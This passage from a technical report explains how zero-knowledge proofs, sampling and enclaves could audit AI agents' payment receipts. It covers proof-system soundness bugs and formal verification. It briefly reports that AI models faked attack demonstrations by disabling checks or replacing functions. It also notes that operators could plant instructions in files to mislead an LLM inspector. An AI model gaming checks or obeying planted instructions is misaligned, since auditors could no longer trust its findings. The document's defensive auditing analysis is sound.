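where $\lambda$ is a fixed exponent. The shortcut is sound only if $u$ comes from a particular subfield, a smaller set of numbers inside the full one. OpenVM stores each number as six coefficients, and membership means that three of them are zero. The library never checked those three. A dishonest prover could therefore set $c = 1$ and $u = 1/f$, which makes both sides equal 1 for any $f$ at all.

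With this flaw, an aggregator could have forged BLS signatures or Groth16 leaf proofs and then made a valid OpenVM proof that they had all passed. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, stress that the core proof system correctly proved the run of a program, and that the fault was in a library the program contained. OpenVM's developers rated the flaw critical and added the three checks in version 1.6.0. INCIBE's public record, *CVE-2026-46669* (2026), lists its severity as 8.7 out of 10.

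The forged $c$ and $u$ would be in the witness, where an auditor cannot see them. To find out whether an old proof was false, someone would have to prove the same receipts again with the corrected version.

An AI auditor called zkao, which zkSecurity sells, found the flaw. Two generations of general-purpose models had already searched OpenVM and labelled several findings critical, but none of those findings was exploitable. Chaliasos and Pham think this is because a zkVM's modules depend closely on each other, so an agent that reads one folder at a time misses errors in how they fit together. zkao also compares code with the research behind it. It flagged the missing check in a scan that took more than nine and a half hours, and people confirmed it. Chaliasos and Pham warn against trusting AI-written demonstrations of an attack, because their models often produced ones that worked only because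 the models had disabled a check or replaced a function.

Zcash had a similar gap for four years in its Orchard pool, which hides transactions. To tie each nullifier to one coin, the circuit has to prove that $Q = kP$, where $P$ is a curve point derived from the owner's address. The circuit computes $kP$ in many rounds. Its constraints forced every round to use the same point, but as BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) explains, they did not require that point to be $P$. A prover could substitute another point to give the same coin a new nullifier each time and spend it repeatedly. In an audit that relies on nullifiers to catch duplicates, the same mistake would let one receipt count many times.

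The security researcher Taylor Hornby found the flaw on 29 May 2026 with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. Zcash's developers fixed it within days. In *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw earlier, but say that cryptography alone cannot settle the question because the pool hides the evidence.

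Zcash did have one safeguard outside the circuit, which is that it publicly counts the coins that enter and leave each pool and lets no more leave than entered. BlockSec notes that an attacker could still withdraw small amounts unnoticed until honest owners tried to withdraw more than was left. An audit can similarly compare the total payments in the proof with the company's bank statements, which would expose invented or missing payments but not an invented email.

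### Fiat–Shamir failures

The hash that replaces the verifier's random choice has to cover everything that the prover could still change. *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir* shows what happens if it leaves out the public input. In the small proof of knowledge from the background section, the verifier checks that $g^s = a\,x^c$ modulo 23, with $g = 2$. If $c$ is $H(a)$ instead of $H(x, a)$, the prover can choose $x$ last. Suppose $a = 9$ and the hash gives $c = 3$. The prover picks $s = 10$ and solves for the public key:

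$$x = \left(\frac{2^{10}}{9}\right)^{1/3} = 6.$$

Both sides of the check equal 12, so the proof passes even though the prover never used a secret key for 6. With realistically large numbers, the prover could not find that key.

In the fleet's audit, $x$ contains the log's root and the number of receipts. If the software leaves either value out of the hash, an aggregator may be able to change that value after making the rest of the proof. A tester can check for this by changing each public input in turn and seeing whether the challenge changes.

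The 2025 attack by Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov works even when the hash covers everything. In the GKR protocol, the verifier tests a claim about a circuit's outputs at a random point. For example, to test the claim that two outputs $y_0$ and $y_1$ are both zero, the verifier picks a random $r$ and checks that

$$y_0(1 - r) + y_1 r = 0.$$

If the claim is false, at most one value of $r$ passes the check. But $r$ is now a hash of the prover's earlier messages, and a malicious circuit can compute that hash as it runs. It then outputs $y_0 = r$ and $y_1 = r - 1$. Neither is normally zero, but $r(1-r) + (r-1)r$ is always zero, so the false claim passes.

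Choosing a hash too complex for the circuit to compute won't work for recursive proofs, because a recursive circuit has to compute that hash. The remaining defence is to control the circuit. An operator that writes its own policy circuit could hide such a trick in it, so someone independent should read the code and ask for an explanation of any step that hashes data for no clear reason.

### Wrong programs, old roots and leaked setup secrets

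A valid proof can be for the wrong program. A zkVM proof shows that a program with a certain hash ran and produced a certain output. An aggregator could write a program that prints "100 million receipts, no breaches" without reading any receipts, and produce a valid proof of its run. The auditor therefore has to compile the reviewed source code and compare the compiled program's hash with the one in the proof. The build must give the same result on every machine, so the operator should publish the exact compiler version and settings. The auditor should use their own copy of the verification key, never one from the file that contains the proof.

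Outdated registry roots cause a less obvious error. Suppose a payment service revokes a stolen signing key on Monday. If the auditor accepts Tuesday's proof against Sunday's key registry, receipts forged with the stolen key will pass because that registry still includes the key. For each period, the auditor should get the registry's root from whoever maintains it and keep a dated copy. The auditor should do the same for lists of revoked hardware keys.

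Groth16 adds the risk of a compromised setup. Its verifier checks that

$$e(A, B) = e(\alpha, \beta)\; e(I, \gamma)\; e(C, \delta),$$

where the point $I$ encodes the public inputs. Suppose someone knows the number $t$ for which $\gamma = t\delta$. They can set $A = \alpha$, $B = \beta$ and $C = -tI$. The last two pairings then cancel, and the equation holds for any public inputs, with no witness at all. In the crudest case, the setup's organisers skip the step that randomises $\delta$ and leave $\gamma$ and $\delta$ equal, so $t$ is 1 and anyone can forge proofs. An auditor can rule this out by comparing two points in the verification key. If a participant in the setup secretly kept $t$, though, the key looks normal. The auditor's protection is the ceremony's record, which should show contributions from people who had no reason to collude.

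### Failed batches and lost receipts

One invalid signature in a batch of receipts stops an honest prover from making the leaf proof, and every merge above it has to wait. If the aggregator has the individual signatures, it can find the bad one by checking each in turn, which takes well under a second for 1,550 XMSS signatures. A failed check on a BLS sum doesn't identify the bad signature, so the aggregator splits the list in half, tests one half, and continues with the half that contains the error. Finding one bad signature among 8,192 this way takes 13 more tests. An aggregator that receives leaf proofs from contractors should verify each one before merging it.

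In a tree, the repair involves proving one leaf again and redoing the eight merges above it. At leanEthereum's measured speeds, this takes about ten seconds, while the full day's job takes more than a day on one laptop.

But the bad receipt may already be in the log, and the audit relation requires a valid signature on every entry. A practical version of the relation would let the proof mark an entry as invalid and publish its position. An operator could abuse this by damaging the signature on C2, the payment of 1,200 euros, so that the proof skips the policy check on that payment. The auditor should therefore request a fresh copy of every invalid receipt from the payment service. The gateway can prevent most such cases by checking each signature on arrival and requesting a replacement for any bad receipt before it enters the log.

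The prover can also fail on valid input, which is easy to notice because no proof appears. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes a RISC-V jump instruction that gets its target address by adding two numbers and setting the last bit of the result to zero. SP1 Hypercube left out the second step, so a valid program that relied on it crashed the prover. Compilers rarely produce such programs, but Gunton warns that an attacker might use the flaw to stop the prover from producing proofs. Succinct fixed it in version 6.1.0.

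Receipts can also be lost after the proof is finished. The proof remains valid, but if it reports three breaches, nobody can find out which payments they were. Nobody can redo the proof either if the software turns out to be flawed, as Nova's did in 2023. Storing a year of the fleet's receipts takes a modest 17 terabytes or so. If the operator has to delete customers' data sooner, it can keep the 32-byte hash of each receipt, which adds up to 3.2 gigabytes a day. It can then still produce a Merkle path for a copy of a receipt that turns up elsewhere.

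### When the cryptography ages

The AI-assisted attack on Hawk does not affect audit files that use Falcon or hash-based signatures, but it was not an isolated case. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that weaknesses their models had found posed no immediate threat to the public and that the companies had restricted access to the findings.

For an archive, the date when someone can first exploit a weakness matters more than the date when the public learns of it, and restricted findings can widen the gap between the two. What an attacker gains depends on which part fails:

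| What fails | What an attacker can do | Does an earlier timestamp protect an old file? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature scheme | Make new receipts with old dates | Yes, if nobody had the attack at that time |
| Proof system | Make new proofs of false statements | Yes, on the same condition |
| Hash function | Find two receipts with the same hash | Only if the timestamp's own hash still holds |
| Encryption of stored receipts | Read them | No |

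The operator therefore has to renew the timestamp before its hash or signature weakens. To do this, the operator hashes the proof and the receipts again with a newer function, signs the result with a newer scheme and publishes it. Hashing only the old Merkle root is not enough, because an attacker who can break the old hash could replace receipts without changing the root. Rehashing a year's receipts takes about half a day on one processor core, and the operator has to have kept them.

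NIST recommends phasing out the ECDSA signature scheme by 2030 and prohibiting it by 2035, as 蕃新聞 reports, so a file from 2026 that must last ten years will still be in use after both dates. An operator can make algorithms easier to replace by naming the signature scheme and hash function in every receipt. During a transition, services can sign each receipt under both the old and new schemes, and the proof can require both signatures.

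### Formal verification

The main remedy for missing constraints is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that software meets its specification. Such a proof covers every possible input, not just those that someone tested. *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* (Sun, 2026) reports that Axiom used the proof assistant Lean to show that OpenVM's circuits for two families of hash functions omit no necessary constraint. The flaw in OpenVM's pairing library was a missing constraint, but these proofs do not cover that library because each component needs its own theorem.

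In November 2026, the Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake announced that leanVM had completed end-to-end formal verification, 蕃新聞 reports. The work is part of a $20 million project that, according to the Ethereum Foundation, covers the circuits for combining signatures, the hash functions used in leanSig and the specification of leanVM itself. This makes leanVM a stronger candidate for an audit. But its developers changed its field and hash function during 2026, so an auditor should check which version the theorems cover. The theorems also don't cover an audit program that someone else writes to run alongside leanVM. If that program doesn't check the order of receipts, the aggregator can still count A1 eight times.

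Claims of formal verification need checking too. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified all 62 core instructions of SP1 Hypercube. Gunton found complete and correct proofs for 51. One theorem assumed that the same value was both 0 and 1, which is impossible, so it proved nothing. Four others compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the specification for loading one. Some proofs were unfinished or missing. The theorems also covered only single instructions and assumed that SP1's memory was consistent from one instruction to the next. These gaps don't show that SP1 accepts false proofs, and the instruction whose theorem proved nothing turned out to be correct. The jump instruction had a theorem, but its assumptions excluded the inputs that crashed the prover.

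FlashProve's developers were more open about the gaps. They used Lean to prove the protocol's soundness and zero-knowledge, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean that accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. A faster C++ verifier is used for everyday checks, and the two gave the same result on every test proof. The developers do not promise that the running code matches the paper and the Lean protocol, so someone has to compare the three by hand. Pogorelec reports that the release includes an interactive tool to help with this. The prover is not formally verified. An error in it cannot make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak private data. An auditor who uses the C++ verifier can recheck a sample of proofs with the Lean one.

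*Formally Verified Security for PQ-DAS / leanDA*, about a related Ethereum design, includes a similar warning that its theorems concern an abstract scheme and do not replace an audit of the production code. Proving security properties of production code itself is becoming practical. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove such properties for the Signal messaging app's protocol library, down to its machine code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people still have to trust about 26,000 lines that define what the code should do and how the processor behaves.

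An auditor must also trust the proof checker. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), who use AI to verify cryptographic code, argue that AI output cannot compromise soundness because every proof must pass Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs. But in August 2026, Lean's developers had to fix soundness bugs in the kernel itself. Lean now comes with four additional kernels and a command that checks a proof with all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of these kernels has its own proof of consistency and checked Lean's entire mathematics library in about 100 seconds, so an auditor can reasonably ask for such a recheck.

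### A checklist for accepting a combined proof

Before accepting the first proof, the auditor should:

1. Compile the audit program from reviewed source code, and confirm that its hash and verification key match the ones in use.
2. Have an independent tester try to prove false records, such as a repeated receipt, a forged signature or a hidden payment of 1,001 euros. The tester should use a prover with its own checks removed, because an ordinary prover may refuse a bad record that the constraints would accept.
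3. Read the statements and assumptions of any formal proofs, confirm which software version they cover, and recheck them with more than one kernel.
4. Ask for the proven security level in bits and, if the system needs a trusted setup, the record of the ceremony.

For each proof, the auditor should:

5. Run the verifier on their own machine, and a second, independently written verifier if one exists.
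6. Compare the registry root, period, policy hash, log root and number of receipts with values obtained outside the proof file.
7. Follow up every reported breach, every invalid entry and every agent that is unexpectedly idle.
8. Compare totals with bank statements and with the services' own counts.
9. Where confidentiality allows, pick 300 receipts at random and ask the services that signed them to confirm them. If 1% of the day's receipts are false, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one.

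Afterwards, the auditor should:

10. Timestamp the proof, and confirm that the operator has stored the receipts and the exact software version.
11. Follow security notices for every component, and ask the operator to prove the affected days again if a soundness flaw appears.

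## Judging whether a combined proof suits an audit

Suppose the day's proof passes, its public values match the ones the auditor obtained elsewhere, and it shows no breaches. The auditor now knows that the published log contains exactly 100 million different receipts, that registered keys signed all of them, that each agent's receipts are numbered from 1 without a gap, and that every receipt passes the policy. This conclusion holds if the cryptography and the audit program are sound and the key holders signed honestly. The proof does not cover actions outside the log or rules outside the policy.

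### Overspending, deception and missing receipts

A proof is a nearly ideal way to check whether any agent overspent, because the limit is a number and the receipts contain the amounts. The auditor and the operator still have to agree on some details. If agents pay in several currencies, the exchange rates should be public inputs, or the operator could pick favourable ones. The policy must also define how refunds count. An agent that pays 900 euros, gets the money back and pays 900 again has spent either 900 or 1,800 euros, depending on whether refunds are subtracted. Once the policy covers these points, a valid proof settles the question for recorded payments.

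Proofs mostly can't establish whether any agent deceived a customer. If a booking agent writes that only one room is left, and the hotel signs its room count every minute, a proof can compare the two numbers. But the agent can also mislead with true statements, for example by praising the view without mentioning the building site in front of it. o1Labs recommends proving instead that an agent stayed within set boundaries, for example that a medical triage agent opened only the patient records it was allowed to. An operator can set similar rules for messages, though each rule excludes only one kind of deception. For example, the rules could require every quoted price to match the price list and every conversation to open with a notice that the customer is talking to an AI.

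How much a combined proof helps an auditor detect actions that left no receipt depends on who issues the receipts. If every service the agents can reach signs numbered receipts and gives the auditor its own count, an agent can hide an action only with a service's help. Even then, the auditor needs a reliable list of those services, which the receipts don't provide. If only the operator's gateway signs, the proof is almost no help.

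### Random samples and full proofs

An auditor could instead check a random sample of the signed log. The operator publishes the log's root, the auditor picks positions at random, and the operator hands over those receipts with their Merkle paths. The auditor must not reveal the positions before the operator publishes the root, because the operator could then clean up just those receipts. If a share $p$ of the receipts is bad, a sample of $k$ includes at least one bad receipt with probability

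$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If 0.1% of the receipts are bad, 4,603 samples give a 99% chance of finding one. With their Merkle paths, they take up about 6 megabytes. But if only one receipt in 100 million is bad, even a million samples give a chance of only about 1%. For a day's 100 million receipts, the sample has to grow quickly as bad receipts become rarer:

| Bad receipts in the log | Sample needed for a 99% chance of finding one |
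|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4,603 |
| 1,000 | About 460,000 |
| 100 | 4.5 million |
| 10 | 37 million |
| 1 | 99 million |

To compare this with a full proof, let $m$ be the number of bad receipts and $f$ the share of the log that the auditor samples. On average the sample contains $fm$ bad receipts, so a full proof accounts for another $(1-f)m$. If each missed bad receipt does harm $L$, and the full proof costs $C$ more than the sample, the full proof pays when

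$$(1-f)\,m\,L > C.$$

When $m$ is large, the auditor can find the problem with a small sample and then demand a full check. A full proof is most useful when $m$ is small, but $L$ must then be large to justify it. A full proof is therefore worthwhile when violations are rare and serious, and the policy must be one that a program can test. Catching a single fraudulent payment of 5 million euros would justify running a few laptops every night, but catching a missing label on an email would not.

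This comparison matters only if the auditor cannot check every receipt directly. Checking them all would be more thorough than a sample and take much less computation than a proof.

Sampling individual receipts also misses violations that span more than one. An agent that makes 60 payments of 20 euros in one day exceeds a daily limit of 1,000 euros, although each receipt looks fine on its own. To catch this, the auditor has to sample agents and check all of their receipts. If one agent in 10,000 is over its limit, a sample of 100 agents has a 1% chance of including it, and the auditor would have to check about a million receipts.

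### Proving only the sampled records

Sampling exposes the chosen receipts to the auditor unless the operator proves that they pass instead of handing them over. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose this approach for training large models. The developer publishes Merkle roots of intermediate results during training. Once the roots are fixed, the auditor picks some of the results at random, and the developer reruns the relevant step and proves in a zkVM that those results are correct.

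Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that if at least 1% of entries are wrong, a check of 4,605 random entries has only a $10^{-20}$ chance of missing them all. Almost the same sample size gave a 1% chance of a miss above, where the error rate $p$ was a tenth as large. The chance of a miss is roughly $e^{-pk}$ for a sample of $k$ entries, so multiplying $p$ by ten multiplies the exponent by ten.

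The researchers estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. An earlier estimate of the overhead of such proofs was about 500,000 times. Nobody has built the system yet, and the researchers expect a first version to take about three years. They list thirteen open problems and consider the riskiest to be a proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights.

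The method is easier to apply to receipts. An operator whose receipts carry XMSS signatures could prove 4,603 of them in about four seconds on leanVM's test laptop, but the proof would miss rare breaches as an ordinary sample does.

An operator can combine a full proof of signatures, order and payment amounts with sampled proofs for checks that need long documents. Hashing 10 KiB of underlying data per call takes about 106 core-hours a day if every call is covered, but about one core-hour a day if only 1% of calls are sampled.

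Sampling also works for proofs of the models' replies. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 0.1% of the fleet's requests, 10,000 randomly chosen FlashProve proofs would almost certainly expose it, but they would have only a 1% chance if it did so for one request in a million.

### Trusted hardware and re-execution

The operator could also run the audit program in protected hardware. The program would check every receipt directly and return the result with a hardware quote, and the auditor would not see the receipts. Even with an overhead of 30%, the top of VET's range, checking the signatures would take about 16 minutes on eight cores, compared with 25.7 hours for leanVM on a laptop.

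The auditor then has to trust more components. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation shows that the intended software is running, not that it is free of flaws or backdoors. A SNARK doesn't show that the audit program is free of them either, but its soundness doesn't depend on the operator's firmware, operating system or processor. A SNARK is therefore safer when the operator has physical access to the machine.

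Another option is for someone else to repeat the computation. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the two fields, describe a version in which this happens only after an objection:

1. The operator publishes a result and puts down a deposit.
2. Anyone who has the inputs can repeat the computation and object within a set period.
3. The two sides commit to every intermediate state of their runs, and an arbiter asks both for the middle one. If the states match, the dispute is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first.
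4. After about 30 such rounds, a run of a billion steps comes down to a single instruction. The arbiter executes it, and the side that was wrong loses its deposit.

This takes very little computation when nobody objects. But it protects the auditor only if an independent party holds all the receipts and repeats the work, so it does not suit confidential records unless a trusted custodian does the checking.

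Both sides must also get identical results from the same inputs. Signatures and payment totals meet this requirement, but language models may not, because they use floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions affects the rounding. Allen and colleagues describe two remedies, Verde, which enforces a fixed order of operations, and TAO, which accepts small differences within limits measured on different hardware. Neither helps to check what an agent did in the outside world, because repeating a payment, for example, would send the money twice.

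### Agentic Witnessing: an AI inspector in an enclave

A language model can judge some questions that no fixed rule can express. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes how such a model could examine private files on an outsider's behalf. The model works inside an enclave, another name for a TEE. Rowstron calls this model the Auditor, but here it is the inspector, and the auditor is the outside party that asks the questions. A session works as follows:

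1. The operator signs a ticket $T$ that limits the session, for example to 40 questions with up to 50 file requests each, and starts the inspector.
2. The hardware signs a quote that covers the inspector's code, a new public key and the ticket, so both sides can confirm which program they are dealing with.
3. The operator sends the inspector a list of the hashes of all its files. If a file later fails to match its hash, the inspector ends the session.
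4. The auditor asks questions. The inspector searches and reads the files, and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".
5. The operator and the inspector sign a running hash of every request $q_i$ and reply $a_i$, where $h$ is the hash of the file list:

$$H_0 = H(h \,\|\, T), \qquad H_i = H(H_{i-1} \,\|\, q_i \,\|\, a_i).$$

The auditor gets the signed answers. The inspector also writes a full report of its reasoning, which only the operator can decrypt.

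An answer with four possible values reveals at most two bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits, far too few to copy a codebase. Rowstron considers this limit low enough to protect a 256-bit key as well, but it applies to one session, and four sessions could reveal 320 bits. The operator should therefore limit the number of sessions too.

Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 research papers, treating the code as private. The inspector used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model. As a control, Rowstron repeated the test with a randomly chosen wrong paper for each codebase:

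| Question | With the right paper | With a wrong paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no |
| Is there good evidence that the code produced the results? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no |

Rowstron checked the unexpected answers for the right papers and judged them correct. For instance, one codebase lacked the operating system changes that its paper described.

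Three other questions were whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was production quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. The answers should not depend on the paper, yet 18 of 63 (29%) changed between the two runs. (Rowstron's figure of under 20% counts all 105 answers.) Eight of the 21 answers about cryptography changed. The results from a coding tool with full access to the files differed from 11 of the inspector's findings, all on these three questions. In several cases the tool found no sign of the insecure cryptography the inspector reported.

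The test left out some of the protection. Rowstron emulated the enclave because the computer had no suitable hardware. The model also ran on its provider's servers, so the provider could see whatever the inspector read. A small model could run inside the enclave, but Rowstron did not test one on these codebases.

A dishonest operator can also hide instructions to the inspector in its files, such as an order to ignore errors. The design does not prevent this, but the signed hashes preserve evidence of it. The auditor may need a court order to see that evidence, since only the operator can open the full report. The auditor can ask the inspector whether the files contain such instructions, but the instructions may fool it again.

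Rowstron checked the protocol with two formal tools, TLA+ and Tamarin. TLA+ explored every state of a model in which the operator shows two versions of a file and reuses old signatures, and confirmed that the auditor never accepts a result unless the signed chain covers everything the inspector read. Tamarin confirmed that an attacker who controls the network cannot obtain the files and that the operator cannot later deny its signature. Neither tool can show that the AI model's answers are right.

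An inspector could read the fleet's messages and look for deception. At one second per message, one inspector would need more than three years to read a day's 100 million messages, so it would have to work on a sample. It would also raise false alarms. If 0.1% of messages are deceptive and the inspector wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a sample of 100,000 messages and find at most about 100 real cases. People would have to review every flag, so the operator would have to let them read the flagged messages.

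### Agents that rely on each other's proofs

Proofs might also help agents from different companies deal with each other. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure is a research project funded with £2.4 million from ARIA, the British research agency where Rowstron works. The project's hypothesis is that agents with no shared history can use proofs to check each other's claims and reach agreements that would otherwise fail.

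Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, gives the example of a steelmaker that wants to prove its steel is low-carbon without disclosing its accounts. It could use proofs of its web sessions with its bank to show that its transactions are genuine, and link each transaction to an invoice. A zero-knowledge proof would then show that the company bought renewable electricity and green hydrogen but no coke, the coal-based fuel used in ordinary blast furnaces. Recursion would allow this proof to incorporate the suppliers' own proofs.

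Kleppmann notes that the company must also prove it does not resell another producer's steel. The company could also have bought coke through a bank account it left out of the proof, which is the same problem as an agent's unrecorded payment. The Centre plans to use prototypes to measure how much such proofs help agents agree, so its hypothesis is still untested.

Allen and colleagues raise an objection that applies to agents in particular. A proof that code is safe covers only a fixed file, and the agent on the other end of the connection may be running different code. They add that the properties people care about most, such as freedom from known vulnerabilities, are hard to express in a circuit.

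The objection matters to someone deciding whether to trust an agent's next action, but it does not affect an audit of receipts. A receipt from the payment service shows that a payment took place, regardless of which program ordered it.

One reply is to use hardware to bind the proof to the running agent. The agent's enclave creates a new key, and the hardware signs a quote that covers this key and the hash of the code. If the agent then signs its messages with the key, the other side knows which code it is dealing with, even if the code itself stays secret. In *πCreds* (2026), which shares five authors with the survey, a language model in an enclave inspects the private code and certifies its properties, linking them to the code's hash. Allen and colleagues present this as the solution to their objection but leave open how well such a model would resist code written to deceive it. The unstable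 answers in Rowstron's test are a reason for caution.

Another approach is to commit to the model's weights. FlashProve ties each reply to a published commitment, and noze describes Attestable's system as doing the same. The recipient then knows which model wrote the reply, whatever machine the model ran on. But the proof arrives after the reply, and it does not cover the software around the model, which controls what the model sees and which tool calls go ahead.

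### Investigating after the proof

If the proof shows three breaches, the auditor still does not know who received the money. The proof can publish the positions of the three receipts in the log, and the operator can then open each one with its Merkle path and the underlying data. The other 99,999,997 receipts stay hidden. The operator could refuse to open the three, so the contract should set a deadline and a penalty. Alternatively, the operator could encrypt every record to an independent custodian's key and prove that the encrypted copies match the receipts. The custodian could then decrypt the three records without the operator's help, though the extra encryption would add to the proving work.

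Before paying for a proof, the operator should decide from whom it needs to hide the data. If it only needs to hide the data from rivals, a confidentiality agreement with the auditor may be enough, and the auditor can check the receipts directly. If the auditor must not see the receipts either, the operator also has to limit the auditor's questions. For example, an auditor who can request a new proof for any payment limit could ask whether all payments were below 500,000 euros, then below 250,000 or 750,000 depending on the answer, and so on. With 20 proofs, the auditor could find the largest payment to the nearest euro, for amounts up to about a million euros. The two sides should therefore agree on the list of policies in advance.

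A proof that is ready at 6:30 the next morning cannot stop a payment made at 10:02. Allen and colleagues make a similar point about reputation systems, which record harm only after it has happened. They recommend spending caps and automatic suspension when an agent behaves unusually. The operator's gateway can enforce such caps in real time, and the daily proof can then show that no recorded payment exceeded them.

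An owner can also get around a limit by running many agents. Ten agents with a daily limit of 1,000 euros each can spend 10,000 euros a day between them. Inside one company, the key registry can list each agent's owner, and the proof can add up payments by owner. This is harder when agents belong to strangers who want to stay anonymous. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal on an Ethereum forum, would give agents credentials they can use without revealing who they are, with nullifiers to prevent double use. That stops one owner from posing as many only if the issuer gives each owner a single credential. *πCreds* suggests that language models in enclaves could help spot owners who pose as many, because these models are good at identifying the people behind anonymous accounts.

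The operator usually pays for the proving, while most of the benefit goes to customers, insurers and regulators. An auditor who decides how much to prove therefore has little reason to limit the amount, whereas an operator has good reason to choose very little. A contract could fix a daily number of sampled proofs and let the auditor order a full proof, which the operator pays for only if it reveals a breach. Similarly, if two agents are negotiating a deal that would earn 200 euros and the evidence costs 300, they should either skip the proof or abandon the deal. Kleppmann reports that the Centre is developing game-theoretic models to weigh such costs and benefits.

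### Legal acceptance

Under the 2024 text of the EU's AI Act, a provider that kept only a combined proof would not comply, because an authority can demand the logs themselves. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 21 lets an authority request access to them. None of these articles mentions succinct or zero-knowledge proofs.

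These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a 2026 amendment moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for many high-risk uses and to August 2028 for others. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes did little more than allow extra time. Many agents will also fall outside the high-risk rules, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary purchasing.

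The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. An operator could prove that every recorded conversation began with such a notice, but the proof would be voluntary supporting evidence. For now, contracts mainly determine whether a combined proof counts. A customer or insurer can agree to accept one, name the exact audit program and policy, and keep the right to open individual records.
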